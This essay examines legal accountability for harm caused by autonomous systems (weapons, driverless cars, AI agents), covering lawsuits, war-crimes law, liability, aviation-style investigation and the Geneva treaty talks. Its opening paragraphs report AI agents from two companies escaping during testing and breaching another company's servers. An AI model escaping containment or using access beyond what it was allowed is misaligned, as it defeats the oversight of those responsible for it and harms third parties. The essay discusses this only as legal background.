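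Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, disagrees. He thinks only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents were capable of it. Repeated escapes do make it harder to call the next one a surprise. But a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers, so his argument supports a finding of recklessness better than one of knowledge. The same difficulty arises with a drone known to hit the wrong target occasionally.

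Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

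The rule stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but LASST still has to show what the company knew. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the state hacking law under which LASST is suing, and that law too covers only someone who acts "knowingly and without permission". LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else's computers.

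In Europe, it is unclear whether the law covers internal testing. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, and lawyers soon disagreed about how broadly the EU's AI Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents got out. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials may still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

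The two companies have so far paid legal fees and received bad publicity because of these lawsuits and inquiries, but they have paid no fines or damages. California's complaint allows for up to 100 more defendants, but it names only OpenAI's companies and no executives or engineers.

### Where the blame went

These are only the cases that somebody sued over, prosecuted or reported. There is no count of all the harm that automated systems have done, so we can't calculate a sanction rate like those for soldiers and police officers. But the known cases show that who gets blamed depends on the kind of legal action.

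Criminal penalties have mostly gone to the person operating the system. Prosecutors can prove that a driver wasn't watching the road much more easily than they can prove what a large company collectively knew. Vasquez and Riad were "moral crumple zones" (people blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over) only in a limited sense, because both had neglected a real duty and both received light penalties without prison time.

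Organisations have paid compensation more often than individual employees have. A civil court can order a company or city to pay without finding a particular employee guilty, and a settlement can also change the rules, as it did in Detroit. Accountability is weakest in war. Governments are largely immune from suits over combat, armies investigate themselves, and the families of people killed in Gaza can't have an expert recover data from Lavender, as the Benavides family's lawyers did from a Tesla.

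Organisations faced penalties in several of these cases, but the people inside them who made the important decisions seldom did. One exception was Cruise's chief executive, who lost his job. No court has punished anyone for cutting the crew of Uber's test cars from two people to one, or for deciding that 20 seconds was long enough to check a name.

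## Whether autonomous systems widen the accountability gap

Courts have punished few of the people behind harmful automated systems, but they also rarely punish soldiers and police officers who kill unlawfully. Heller argues that an accountability gap therefore counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

### The soldier's honest mistake

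If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance because its software misidentified it as a tank, and nobody intended or foresaw this, nobody is guilty of a war crime. But a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank isn't guilty either. Heller gives several similar examples. Wind carries a bombardier's bombs from a military base into a neighbourhood. Children creep up behind a soldier and poke toy guns into his back, and he turns and shoots before he realises they are children. Another soldier kills a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed animal is a grenade. Heller concludes that the important question is whether machines will make such mistakes more often than soldiers do, and he expects that they will eventually make fewer.

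Heller is right that criminal law treats the two kinds of honest mistake alike. But a "larger" gap can mean either more unpunishable deaths or a larger share of wrongful deaths that are unpunishable. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people, 20 by murder and 80 by honest mistake. A court could convict somebody only for the murders. If machines did the same work and killed 60 people, all by mistake, a court could convict nobody. The unpunishable share would rise from 80% to 100%, but the number of unpunishable deaths would fall from 80 to 60. There seems little reason to care more about the share than the number, so on these invented figures Heller would win the argument.

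### Bo's reply

Bo doubts that anyone can reliably compare how often people and machines misidentify targets. There are no good statistics on how often people do so in war. A machine's accuracy rate is based on a sample of data and may not hold in the next war. States also have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful.

She is right that the figures for human mistakes are unreliable, since the American military undercounted even the deaths from its own air strikes. But without reliable figures, critics can't show that machines make more mistakes than soldiers, and Heller can't show that they will make fewer. Outside investigators could reduce the uncertainty by examining random samples of attacks by people and by machines.

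Bo also argues that people and machines rarely act separately. Engineers choose the data, software proposes a target, and an officer who has learned to trust the software approves it. If the target is a family home, any deaths result from human and machine errors that compounded each other. This makes it seriously difficult for a court to decide whose error it was, but it is less of a problem for an army choosing whether to use the software, because the army can compare how many civilians are killed by crews with and without it.

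Her remaining objection is that today's impunity should be corrected rather than become the standard for machines. She attributes that impunity partly to laws aimed mainly at intended harm and to a lack of political will. Much of the record supports her, since governments chose to pardon soldiers and to let the military police investigate events their own branch had taken part in. But her objection supports holding everyone to a higher standard. It counts against autonomous weapons specifically only if reforms would work better on soldiers than on the people who build and launch machines.

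### From a death to a defendant

Whether autonomous systems widen the accountability gap depends on what happens at each stage between a death and a penalty. The first stage is noticing that something went wrong. With soldiers, this often depends on a comrade who is willing to report it, and only about half of the American troops surveyed in Iraq said they would. A drone that flies alone has no comrade to report its errors. It may keep a detailed log, but the log records how the software classified its targets. If the software mistook a clinic for a barracks, the log will show a successful attack on a barracks, and the error will come to light only if somebody compares the log with reports from the ground.

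Logs are more useful for tracing a known death to its cause. Soldiers can forget a raid, or say they have, but a drone's records last unless someone deletes them. Heller cites a 2022 report, co-written by Bo, that lists digital trails and logs among the features that could help an investigation. With access to the software and sensor data, an investigator could also rerun the attack, change one detail such as a uniform, and see whether the system still fires.

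Nobody can rerun a soldier's decision, and his own explanation of it may be wrong. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) review psychological research suggesting that people often don't know why they acted and invent reasons without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant therefore doubt that opaque decision-making distinguishes AI from people.

Rerunning the attack may still show only that the software confuses two uniforms, not who is to blame. Responsible Statecraft describes what Laurie Blank of Emory University calls "temporal accountability collapse", in which errors enter a system during training, years before a strike, and by the time somebody dies the link to the original human mistake is obscure.

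A prosecutor then has to prove a mental element, and here machines can widen the gap. Heller's examples involve soldiers who have no doubts, but a gunner might think that a vehicle may be an ambulance and fire anyway. He would be reckless, and some courts could convict him. If a machine fires at the same vehicle because its software's confidence score met a 60% cutoff, the machine has no guilty mind, and the officer who chose the cutoff months earlier never saw the vehicle. Heller would call the officer reckless if he knew the cutoff could lead to a war crime. That may be right, but the officer could reply that every cutoff carries some risk, and a court would have to decide how much was too much.

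In one respect, a machine makes the prosecutor's job easier, because somebody probably wrote its cutoff down, while a gunner can deny that he ever had a doubt. We can't tell how much the gap would widen overall, because the military has investigated too few mistaken strikes to show how many were reckless.

### Many hands

It can also be hard to find the right defendant. Critics call this the problem of "many hands", because programmers, testers, commanders and operators can all blame one another. Heller answers that a gap exists only if none of them is guilty, so involving more people may make a gap less likely. He imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who launched it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested its object recognition did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer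 of aiding and abetting a war crime.

This conviction is less secure than Heller suggests. A person can normally be convicted of aiding and abetting only if someone else committed a crime, and the officer committed none. A prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, like the woman who had her son put poison in his father's tea. But she wanted her husband dead, while the programmer may not have known that anyone would send the weapon near policemen. Heller notes that the International Criminal Court requires proof of intent and knowledge for everyone except commanders.

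The example also shows that having more suspects doesn't solve the problem of knowledge being split between people. A soldier may know both that he can't tell the uniforms apart and that there are policemen in the street. With an autonomous weapon, the programmer may know only that it can't tell the uniforms apart, and the officer may know only that there are policemen in the street. Each then knows too little to be guilty, even though together they know enough to prevent the deaths.

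Statistics can partly make up for this. If a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 50 launches, its operator takes a 2% risk each time. A general who approves 200 launches faces a 98% chance that at least one will go wrong, and with 1,000 launches he can be practically certain. The person with the most authority can therefore be the most certain that people will die by mistake. This may not make him guilty, because lawyers disagree about whether guilt requires him to foresee the deaths of particular people. A general who sends out human crews can also expect some mistakes, but he is less likely to have a measured error rate.

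Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove in a formal model that the problem of assigning responsibility becomes insoluble beyond a certain level of autonomy. They set four conditions for a fair system of individual accountability:

- People bear responsibility only for what they helped to cause.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than he could have foreseen.
- For every type of outcome, at least one participant bears a meaningful share.
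- The shares account for all the responsibility.

They prove that no system can satisfy all four once the machines are autonomous enough and people and machines influence each other in a loop. In their model, more oversight or better audits don't help unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy.

If an officer could foresee enough to bear 30% of the responsibility and an engineer enough to bear 20%, nobody bears the other half. The same gap arises without any machine when the wind carries bombs into a neighbourhood. The theorem is a reason to expect the gap to grow with autonomy, but it doesn't show that machines have already made it larger than it is when only humans are involved. A legal system can also drop one of the theorem's conditions, for example by making manufacturers pay for harm they could not foresee.

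### One fault in every machine

At the last stage, somebody has to prevent the same mistake from happening again. An army can discipline a soldier who shot at the wrong people, but that doesn't correct the same misunderstanding in other regiments. If one drone can't recognise a police uniform, neither can any other drone running the same software, but engineers can correct all of them at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army meets 1,000 police patrols a month. Its soldiers mistakenly attack one patrol in 500, or two a month. Drones doing the same work have a fault that makes them attack one in 50, or 20 a month. If engineers fix the fault after a month, the drones will have attacked 20 patrols and will attack no more, while the soldiers will reach the same total after ten months. If the repair takes a year, the drones will have attacked 240 patrols, a total the soldiers would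 take ten years to reach.

Being able to correct a whole fleet is therefore a large advantage only if somebody looks for faults and reports them quickly. For years the American military drew few lessons from its own assessments of air strikes, and an army that works this way would probably leave a fault in place. An update can also introduce a new fault into every machine.

### How much safer a machine has to be

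We can work out how much the loss of deterrence matters. Let h be the number of people soldiers would wrongly kill in a campaign if nobody held them to account, and d the share of those deaths that accountability prevents. Let m and d′ be the same quantities for machines, where d′ depends on how accountability affects the people who design, buy and launch them. Machines do less harm only if

m × (1 − d′) < h × (1 − d)

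Suppose that h is 20 and d is 10%, so the soldiers kill 18 people.

| Machine deaths without accountability (m) | Share accountability prevents (d′) | Actual deaths | Compared with the soldiers' 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 0% | 19 | Worse |
| 15 | 0% | 15 | Better |
| 19 | 10% | 17.1 | Better |
| 22 | 20% | 17.6 | Better |

If m is 19 and no one is accountable for the machine, it makes fewer errors than unaccountable soldiers would, but the loss of deterrence more than cancels that gain. If m is 22, the machine makes more errors than unaccountable soldiers would before accountability is applied, but it ends up safer than accountable soldiers because accountability works better on its makers than on soldiers.

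If nobody is accountable for the machine at all, it has to improve on unaccountable soldiers by more than d. If d is 1%, it needs to kill fewer than 19.8 people, which is easy to achieve. If d is 50%, it needs to kill fewer than 10. No study has measured d for unlawful killings by soldiers. Their low conviction rates suggest d is small, but police killings fell after new prosecutors took office, even though prosecutors rarely charge officers. Accountability may therefore prevent more deaths than conviction rates alone suggest.

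An army can't observe h, because its soldiers already work under some accountability. It can only count the 18 deaths that occur. If it compares these with the deaths machines cause in real use, it doesn't need to know d, and a critic who adds a penalty for lost deterrence counts that loss twice.

The comparison is less reliable if the machine's figure comes from tests. A company has good reason to be careful while it is trying to win a contract, but that reason may disappear once the army has bought the product. A machine that would cause 15 deaths at the rate measured in tests might cause 19 in service.

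Better courts can also change the result. Suppose reforms of the kind Bo wants raised d for soldiers to 40% but did nothing for machines. The soldiers would then kill 12 people, so the machine that kills 15 would no longer be better than the soldiers.

Both sides of the inequality are totals, so the number of attacks also matters. A machine that kills 15 people where soldiers would kill 18 is safer per attack, but if it leads the army to attack three times as often, it kills 45. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make it easier for democratic states to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers will die. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

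### Wanting someone to punish

People also want accountability for reasons unrelated to preventing future deaths. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that robots will leave people wanting to punish somebody when nobody deserves it. He cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even when doing so left the punishers worse off. In other experiments, people matched penalties to the offender's blame, even if they said they favoured deterrence. Fines may not satisfy the desire to punish. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks.

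Danaher wrote about everyday robots, not weapons, and he didn't object to their use. He feared that people would look for scapegoats, or would lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. Manufacturers might design robots to look more human so that people would blame the robots. He also thought opponents of retribution might get a better hearing when there was nobody to punish.

His retribution gap arises when people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He acknowledges that no one escapes deserved punishment in such cases, but thinks the risk of scapegoating should worry even people who believe punishment should depend only on what someone deserves. If the aim is simply to punish the guilty, soldiers have a worse record than machines, because a soldier who murders a prisoner and goes free escapes a punishment he deserved, whereas nobody deserves punishment for a machine error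 that no one could have prevented. Retribution is therefore a weak reason to prefer soldiers to machines, unless armies start punishing guilty soldiers more reliably.

### Someone who has to answer

Victims and their families may want an explanation more than a punishment. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes someone hurt by a friend's carelessness who shows she is upset partly to get recognition, an apology and better behaviour in future.

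Vallor and Vierkant think AI threatens this kind of exchange most. They compare two patients permanently disabled by a wrong diagnosis. One patient's doctor may have no idea, even afterwards, why she got it wrong, but she still has to answer to him, and her reputation and job are at risk. An automated system diagnosed the other patient, and the only medical professional involved occasionally checks samples of its results. Nobody involved is exposed to this patient's anger in a way that might change how they work. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap.

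Modern armies already have this gap. The villagers whose relatives died in the bombing of Tokhar never met the people who chose the target, and the military authorised no payments. Logs could help explain such a death, but a family may also want to hear from a person, who needn't be to blame. In another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples, someone borrows a friend's car and a passing driver damages it while it is parked. The borrower did nothing wrong, but still owes the friend an explanation and help reporting the damage to the police. An officer could answer to a family in the same way for what his weapon did, if his army allows it.

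The possibility of punishment may also matter, even if armies rarely punish anyone. Sparrow thought we owe this possibility to the people we kill as a sign of respect. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) replies that a sign of respect is worth much less than a life, and that we can show respect in other ways, such as monuments to the dead or a minute's silence. In his view, the most powerful way to respect civilians is to do everything possible to avoid killing them, even if that requires autonomous weapons.

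This argument is convincing if the machines save lives. If they don't, a monument is a poor substitute for a culprit whom a court can question. Königs also doesn't consider a practical benefit of having someone to punish, which is that a later government can still prosecute them. Australia charged Ben Roberts-Smith more than a decade after the alleged murders, and although the delay harmed the investigation, there was still somebody to charge. If nobody is guilty of a killing, a later government has no one to prosecute.

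### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think the problem is largely imaginary. Königs argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, arise only where nobody acted carelessly or maliciously. Suppose an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its dangers, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is to blame for not trying. Since careless people remain blameworthy, Königs sees no reason why autonomous machines should make anyone less careful.

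This is a good answer to Sparrow's prediction that autonomous weapons would have disastrous consequences for the conduct of war, but only as an account of what people deserve. Königs says he is discussing the penalties people may justly face, not those they actually face, whereas deterrence depends on the penalties they expect. A careless engineer can be blameworthy and still go unpunished, because most war crimes require more than negligence and a prosecutor may be unable to prove what she knew. Closing the responsibility gap in Königs's sense would not narrow this gap in enforcement.

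Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody can consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist and call them harmless, since calling something a gap already implies that something is wrong. The disagreement is mostly about what "gap" means. Königs considered a definition under which a gap exists only where it would be appropriate to hold somebody responsible, and said he would then deny that there are any.

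Daniel Tigard denies that autonomous systems create a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, if we can trace responsibility for a machine's act to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't be responsible either, then the demand for a culprit is mistaken and there is still no gap to fill. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI doesn't cause a responsibility gap.

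Tigard's argument is sound if a gap means that a guilty person is missing. But it does not show that victims should accept having nobody to turn to. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that disputes like this one continue an older disagreement about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Someone who thinks a victim's resentment itself creates a claim on other people will not be satisfied to hear that the resentment has no proper target.

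Tigard still wants people to bear some accountability. According to Vallor and Vierkant, he points out that we already hold owners accountable when their dogs bite unpredictably. An owner may not have been able to foresee the first bite, but the neighbours can still insist that he keep the dog on a lead.

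## What accountability for AI systems has to achieve

Much of what people need after a machine kills someone may not require proof that anyone did wrong. Similarly, after a dog bites someone, the neighbours can ask its owner to keep it on a lead and pay the doctor's fee without proving that he was at fault. The record of soldiers and police officers suggests that accountability has five purposes, and only the last seems to require a guilty person, though not always.

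| What accountability has to do | An example from the human record | Does it need a culpable person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get somebody to notice the harm | An officer searched strike logs near a cemetery and missed 11 people killed outside a house in Mosul | No |
| Find the cause | The American military recommended full investigations in fewer than one in eight credible cases | No, and fear of punishment can silence witnesses |
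| Give someone who can prevent a repeat a reason to do it | New York reviewed every police shot after 1972, and shootings fell | No, but it needs someone with power |
| Give victims an answer and compensation | Detroit paid Robert Williams; the villagers of Tokhar got nothing | No |
| Affirm the norm | A jury convicted Sean Grayson of murder | Yes for deliberate killings, probably not for mistakes |

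The person who can prevent a repeat is often not the one a court could most easily convict. An analyst who gets 20 seconds to check a name can't decide to take an hour, but the general who set that pace can allow him more time.

If a soldier shoots a prisoner on purpose, it's hard to see what could replace a trial as a way of condemning the act. If a death was a mistake, a public finding that the attack should not have happened might be enough, provided it comes from someone other than the unit that attacked. There is little evidence on this, because studies of trials have struggled to separate the effect of teaching people that an act is wrong from the effect of making them afraid of punishment.

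### Making states pay

A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes damages. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no person was at fault. In a 2022 article with the same title, she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

States already accept responsibility for their breaches. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a 2022 report in which governments agreed that every wrongful act involving these weapons "entails international responsibility of that State". But an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a breach, and the victim's family usually has no court where it can bring a claim. The extension in Crootof's later version would cover such mistakes and give the family a way to get compensation.

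It could also give a defence ministry a reason to take care, if the sums are large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra hour of surveillance costs $5,000 and lowers the chance of a mistaken strike from 2% to 1%. If a mistaken strike kills four people on average, the extra hour saves an average of 0.04 lives. It pays for itself only if the ministry would owe at least $125,000 per death. American condolence payments in Iraq were commonly about $2,500, and at that rate the extra hour would save the ministry an average of $100 in payments.

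Governments have occasionally paid much more. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, at up to $300,000 per victim, without admitting liability. At that rate the extra hour would be worth $12,000. But American courts had dismissed the families' lawsuits, and the United States settled only because Iran had sued it at the International Court of Justice, whereas the people of Tokhar had no government that would sue on their behalf.

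A price can also make people feel entitled to do what they are paying for. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, tested this at ten day-care centres in Haifa. When six of the centres began fining parents for late pickups, about twice as many parents came late, and the lateness continued after the fine ended. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt that they were buying her time. Armies may not respond as parents did, but an army with a budget line for dead civilians might come to treat their deaths as an ordinary expense. Payment is therefore safer if it never closes the investigation. It should also come out of the budget of the command that approved the strike, since the experience of American cities shows that payments from general funds may change little.

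### A crime of carelessness

An active protection system detects rockets fired at a tank and shoots them down. If the system misfires and kills a group of civilians, the officer who switched it on has clearly caused their deaths. A post on the ICRC's blog, written after an experts' meeting in April 2016, says a court probably could not convict him, because he neither intended the deaths nor knew they would happen. The post argues against stretching the idea of intent to cover him, since few people would convict an officer because a generally reliable soldier under him suddenly shot a civilian. The remaining options are to settle for state responsibility or to create an international crime of negligence, similar to the negligent homicide offences in many countries.

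One reader replied that, outside war, people are already held accountable for harm caused by a malfunctioning device. If explosives set to demolish a building at four o'clock go off at two, while workers are still inside, someone faces a negligence charge even though the timer failed.

The problem with a negligence crime is that prosecutors would probably charge the operator, as they did after the Uber and Tesla crashes, because the operator's carelessness is the easiest to prove. The threat of prosecution would also give operators a reason not to report near misses.

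A recklessness offence for those who approve a system seems fairer, because they have time to think and often know its measured error rate. But every rate above zero means some deaths, so a judge would have to decide how much risk is too much. Testing before use can supply that limit. If a ministry has cleared a drone only for daylight use over open country, an officer who knowingly flies it over a town at night has broken a clear, written rule. Such a rule is closer to the police shooting rules that seem to have worked in New York and Philadelphia than to a vague duty to be reasonable. If breaking the rule is itself an offence, the law can also punish carelessness before it kills someone.

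### Human control or certification

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, told diplomats in Geneva that meaningful accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control". That phrase can mean either that a person approves every attack or that people decide beforehand where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what.

Requiring a person to approve every attack puts someone on record as having approved it, but the accounts of Lavender suggest that this doesn't ensure the person could have prevented any harm. Limits set beforehand look more promising, because whoever sets them has time to think. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the government experts' group on these weapons, lists limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks. It also calls for a way to shut the weapon down and a ban on the weapon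 significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. These limits would reduce the number of ambulances a drone encounters, but they wouldn't protect an ambulance already inside the area.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for "meaningful human certification" instead. She doubted that a person under pressure identifies targets well enough to be a safeguard, and wanted rigorous testing, before anyone uses a weapon, to show that it does better than people. Heller also prefers this approach, which fits his view that the number of mistakes matters more than who makes them.

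Such tests have to be very large. If a weapon makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a drone attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the ambulances it encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters without an error. If all 3,000 took place by day, testers learn almost nothing about how the drone performs at night, and they may have to start again after a software update.

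Testers may not know what to test. In September 2026 the experts defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observes that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change with the circumstances. The network could therefore fire using a combination of parts that nobody has tested.

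Outsiders also have little chance to check the work. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful. But according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), no state has publicly disclosed such a review for an AI-driven cyber tool.

### Suing the maker

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that it was careless. It puts the cost on the company that can correct every machine at once. The EU's new rules, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, count software as a product and allow a court to presume a defect if the maker doesn't disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. That would help in cases like the one against Tesla, where the company said it didn't have data that an expert later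 recovered.

Military suppliers are much better protected. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), an American contractor escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition is useful even if no victim wins, because it gives the company a reason to report a fault in writing, and the letter proves what the army knew. However, contractors have other defences for harm in combat, so some may feel safe without reporting faults.

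People harmed by police robots or commercial AI agents can usually go to court, so liability works better for these systems than for weapons. But the victim still has to prove that the system was defective, and a system with a 1% error rate may be working exactly as its maker promised.

### What aviation does differently

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Prosecutors and victims can bring separate cases over the same crash. In the United States, a court hearing a claim for damages can't admit the safety board's report on the probable cause as evidence. Airliners must carry recorders, so investigators depend less on anyone's memory or goodwill.

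Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers who promptly reported their own errors would not face punishment, with exceptions such as sabotage. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under the new law, up from about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, presumably because controllers had not been reporting most of these incidents.

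This is good evidence that the threat of punishment hides errors. It is weaker evidence that removing the threat saves lives, because a count of reports doesn't measure safety. It also matters who receives the reports. The American aviation regulator started a similar scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, and NASA took over the scheme the next year.

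The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what this model can and can't do. The American regulator had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own staff. In October 2018, software that relied on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air jet, which crashed into the sea and killed 189 people. Investigators soon identified the software's part in the crash, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing redesigned the software. A jury later acquitted the only employee whom prosecutors had charged. Boeing corrected the fault even though nobody went to prison, but only after the second crash.

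Militaries already know how to separate safety investigations from disciplinary ones. When the US Air Force loses an aircraft, one board investigates for safety, and witnesses can speak to it in confidence. A separate board gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and the public. The Air Force does this because it wants to stop losing pilots and aircraft, and it has no such direct interest in preventing the loss of someone else's ambulance.

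### Would states do this for machines?

States that seldom pay compensation, investigate or disclose what happened when their soldiers kill civilians have little obvious reason to do so when their drones kill civilians. The Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian deaths already included several of these measures, but a new defense secretary cut most of its staff. In war, states probably won't adopt such measures unless someone outside the army can put pressure on them.

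It is much weaker outside war. A court can order a city to pay for harm a police robot causes, and a regulator can take a fleet of driverless taxis off the road. An AI company that wants to sell its agents needs permission, insurance or at least customers, all of which can depend on whether it keeps records and reports incidents.

Using machines may also remove one motive for silence. Soldiers stay silent to keep comrades out of prison, but nobody goes to prison when an engineer finds that a camera confuses two vehicles, and the army may get its money back from the supplier. However, the officials who chose the supplier will be embarrassed, and both the army and the supplier can claim that the software is secret.

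Malik and colleagues propose a way to force disclosure about autonomous cyber weapons. A government would have to notify a legislative committee that is cleared to see secrets within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon for an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could also question the weapon's reviewers in closed session. Malik and colleagues expect that reviewers would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than in a written summary, but they know of no direct test of this idea. They also examined six existing oversight bodies in different countries and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, because the laws that give these committees access to secrets often withhold particular operations from them.

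If a legislature won't act, pressure would most plausibly come from allies, donors and buyers. A government buying drones can require in the contract that they keep logs, and a government donating them can demand reports on whom they hit. Aid seems to have influenced how some governments treat civilians, though the evidence is mixed. These measures would have little effect on a rich state that makes its own weapons.

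### The talks in Geneva

International law does not yet require any of this specifically for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva by giving their experts two years to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that they put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

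The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the experts' task was to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

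The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Reuters (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules, which around 100 countries supported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point favoured a binding instrument in general, and 76 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft.

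The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. It wants more than the draft offered, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is unlikely to stop being a military target, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time the weapon finds it.

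Under the December 2025 draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States would ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command, train their personnel, and set up "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. A July 2026 version added that a weapon's operation should be traceable and explainable, which could support a duty to keep logs.

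This leaves out much of what the five jobs require. The investigators would be internal, so an army could keep investigating itself. They would have to act only where there might be a violation, and a machine's error may not be one. The December draft contains nothing about paying victims or publishing findings. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates in September that he had cut a paragraph near the end to its "essence" to avoid interfering in "internal matters". The paragraph was apparently the one on investigations. Türkiye then stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text's references to human control create no new legal standards.

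### An ambulance at night

The best-supported combination is a set of clear limits on use, logs that the unit can't alter, outside checks on a sample of attacks, and safety investigations separate from any prosecution. The evidence for it comes from police shooting rules and aviation, not from war. There is little evidence that compensation without proof of fault deters anyone, but it belongs in the combination too, mainly because victims need the money.

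Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley at night. The drone hits an aid group's armoured ambulance and kills the driver, a medic and two patients. Its log records a successful attack on a troop carrier.

The aid group reports its crew missing. Under this system, a team outside the chain of command already has a copy of the log, so nobody can delete it or claim that no strike matches. Even if the aid group had said nothing, the team might have caught the fault through routine checks. If the drones make 1,000 attacks and get one in 50 wrong, checking 50 attacks at random against other evidence gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 100 raises that to 87%.

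The safety investigators rerun the attack with the stored sensor data. Given a daylight picture, the software recognises the red cross and holds fire. Given the thermal image from that night, it fires, because a painted cross may not show up in a picture made from heat. The ICRC's proposed restriction would not have prevented this, since some armoured ambulances share a hull with a troop carrier, which is military by nature. The investigators have the power to suspend night attacks by every drone running the software, and they use it that day. The engineers and operators tell them what they know, because the investigators can't pass their statements to a prosecutor.

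A prosecutor can still collect her own evidence, and whether anyone is guilty depends on what she finds. If the ministry had cleared the drone only for daylight and the commander knew it, he broke a plain rule. If a tester had warned in writing that the software couldn't recognize the emblem at night, and an official read the warning and approved night attacks anyway, she can try to show that the official was reckless. If nobody had thought of the problem, there is no crime, and probably no one who deserves to be punished.

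The ministry pays the four families in all three cases, before the prosecutor finishes. An officer with authority over the drones meets them, or writes if they can't meet safely, and explains what happened. The investigators publish their finding that the attack should not have taken place. Night attacks stay suspended until the corrected software passes a new test on ambulances in the dark.
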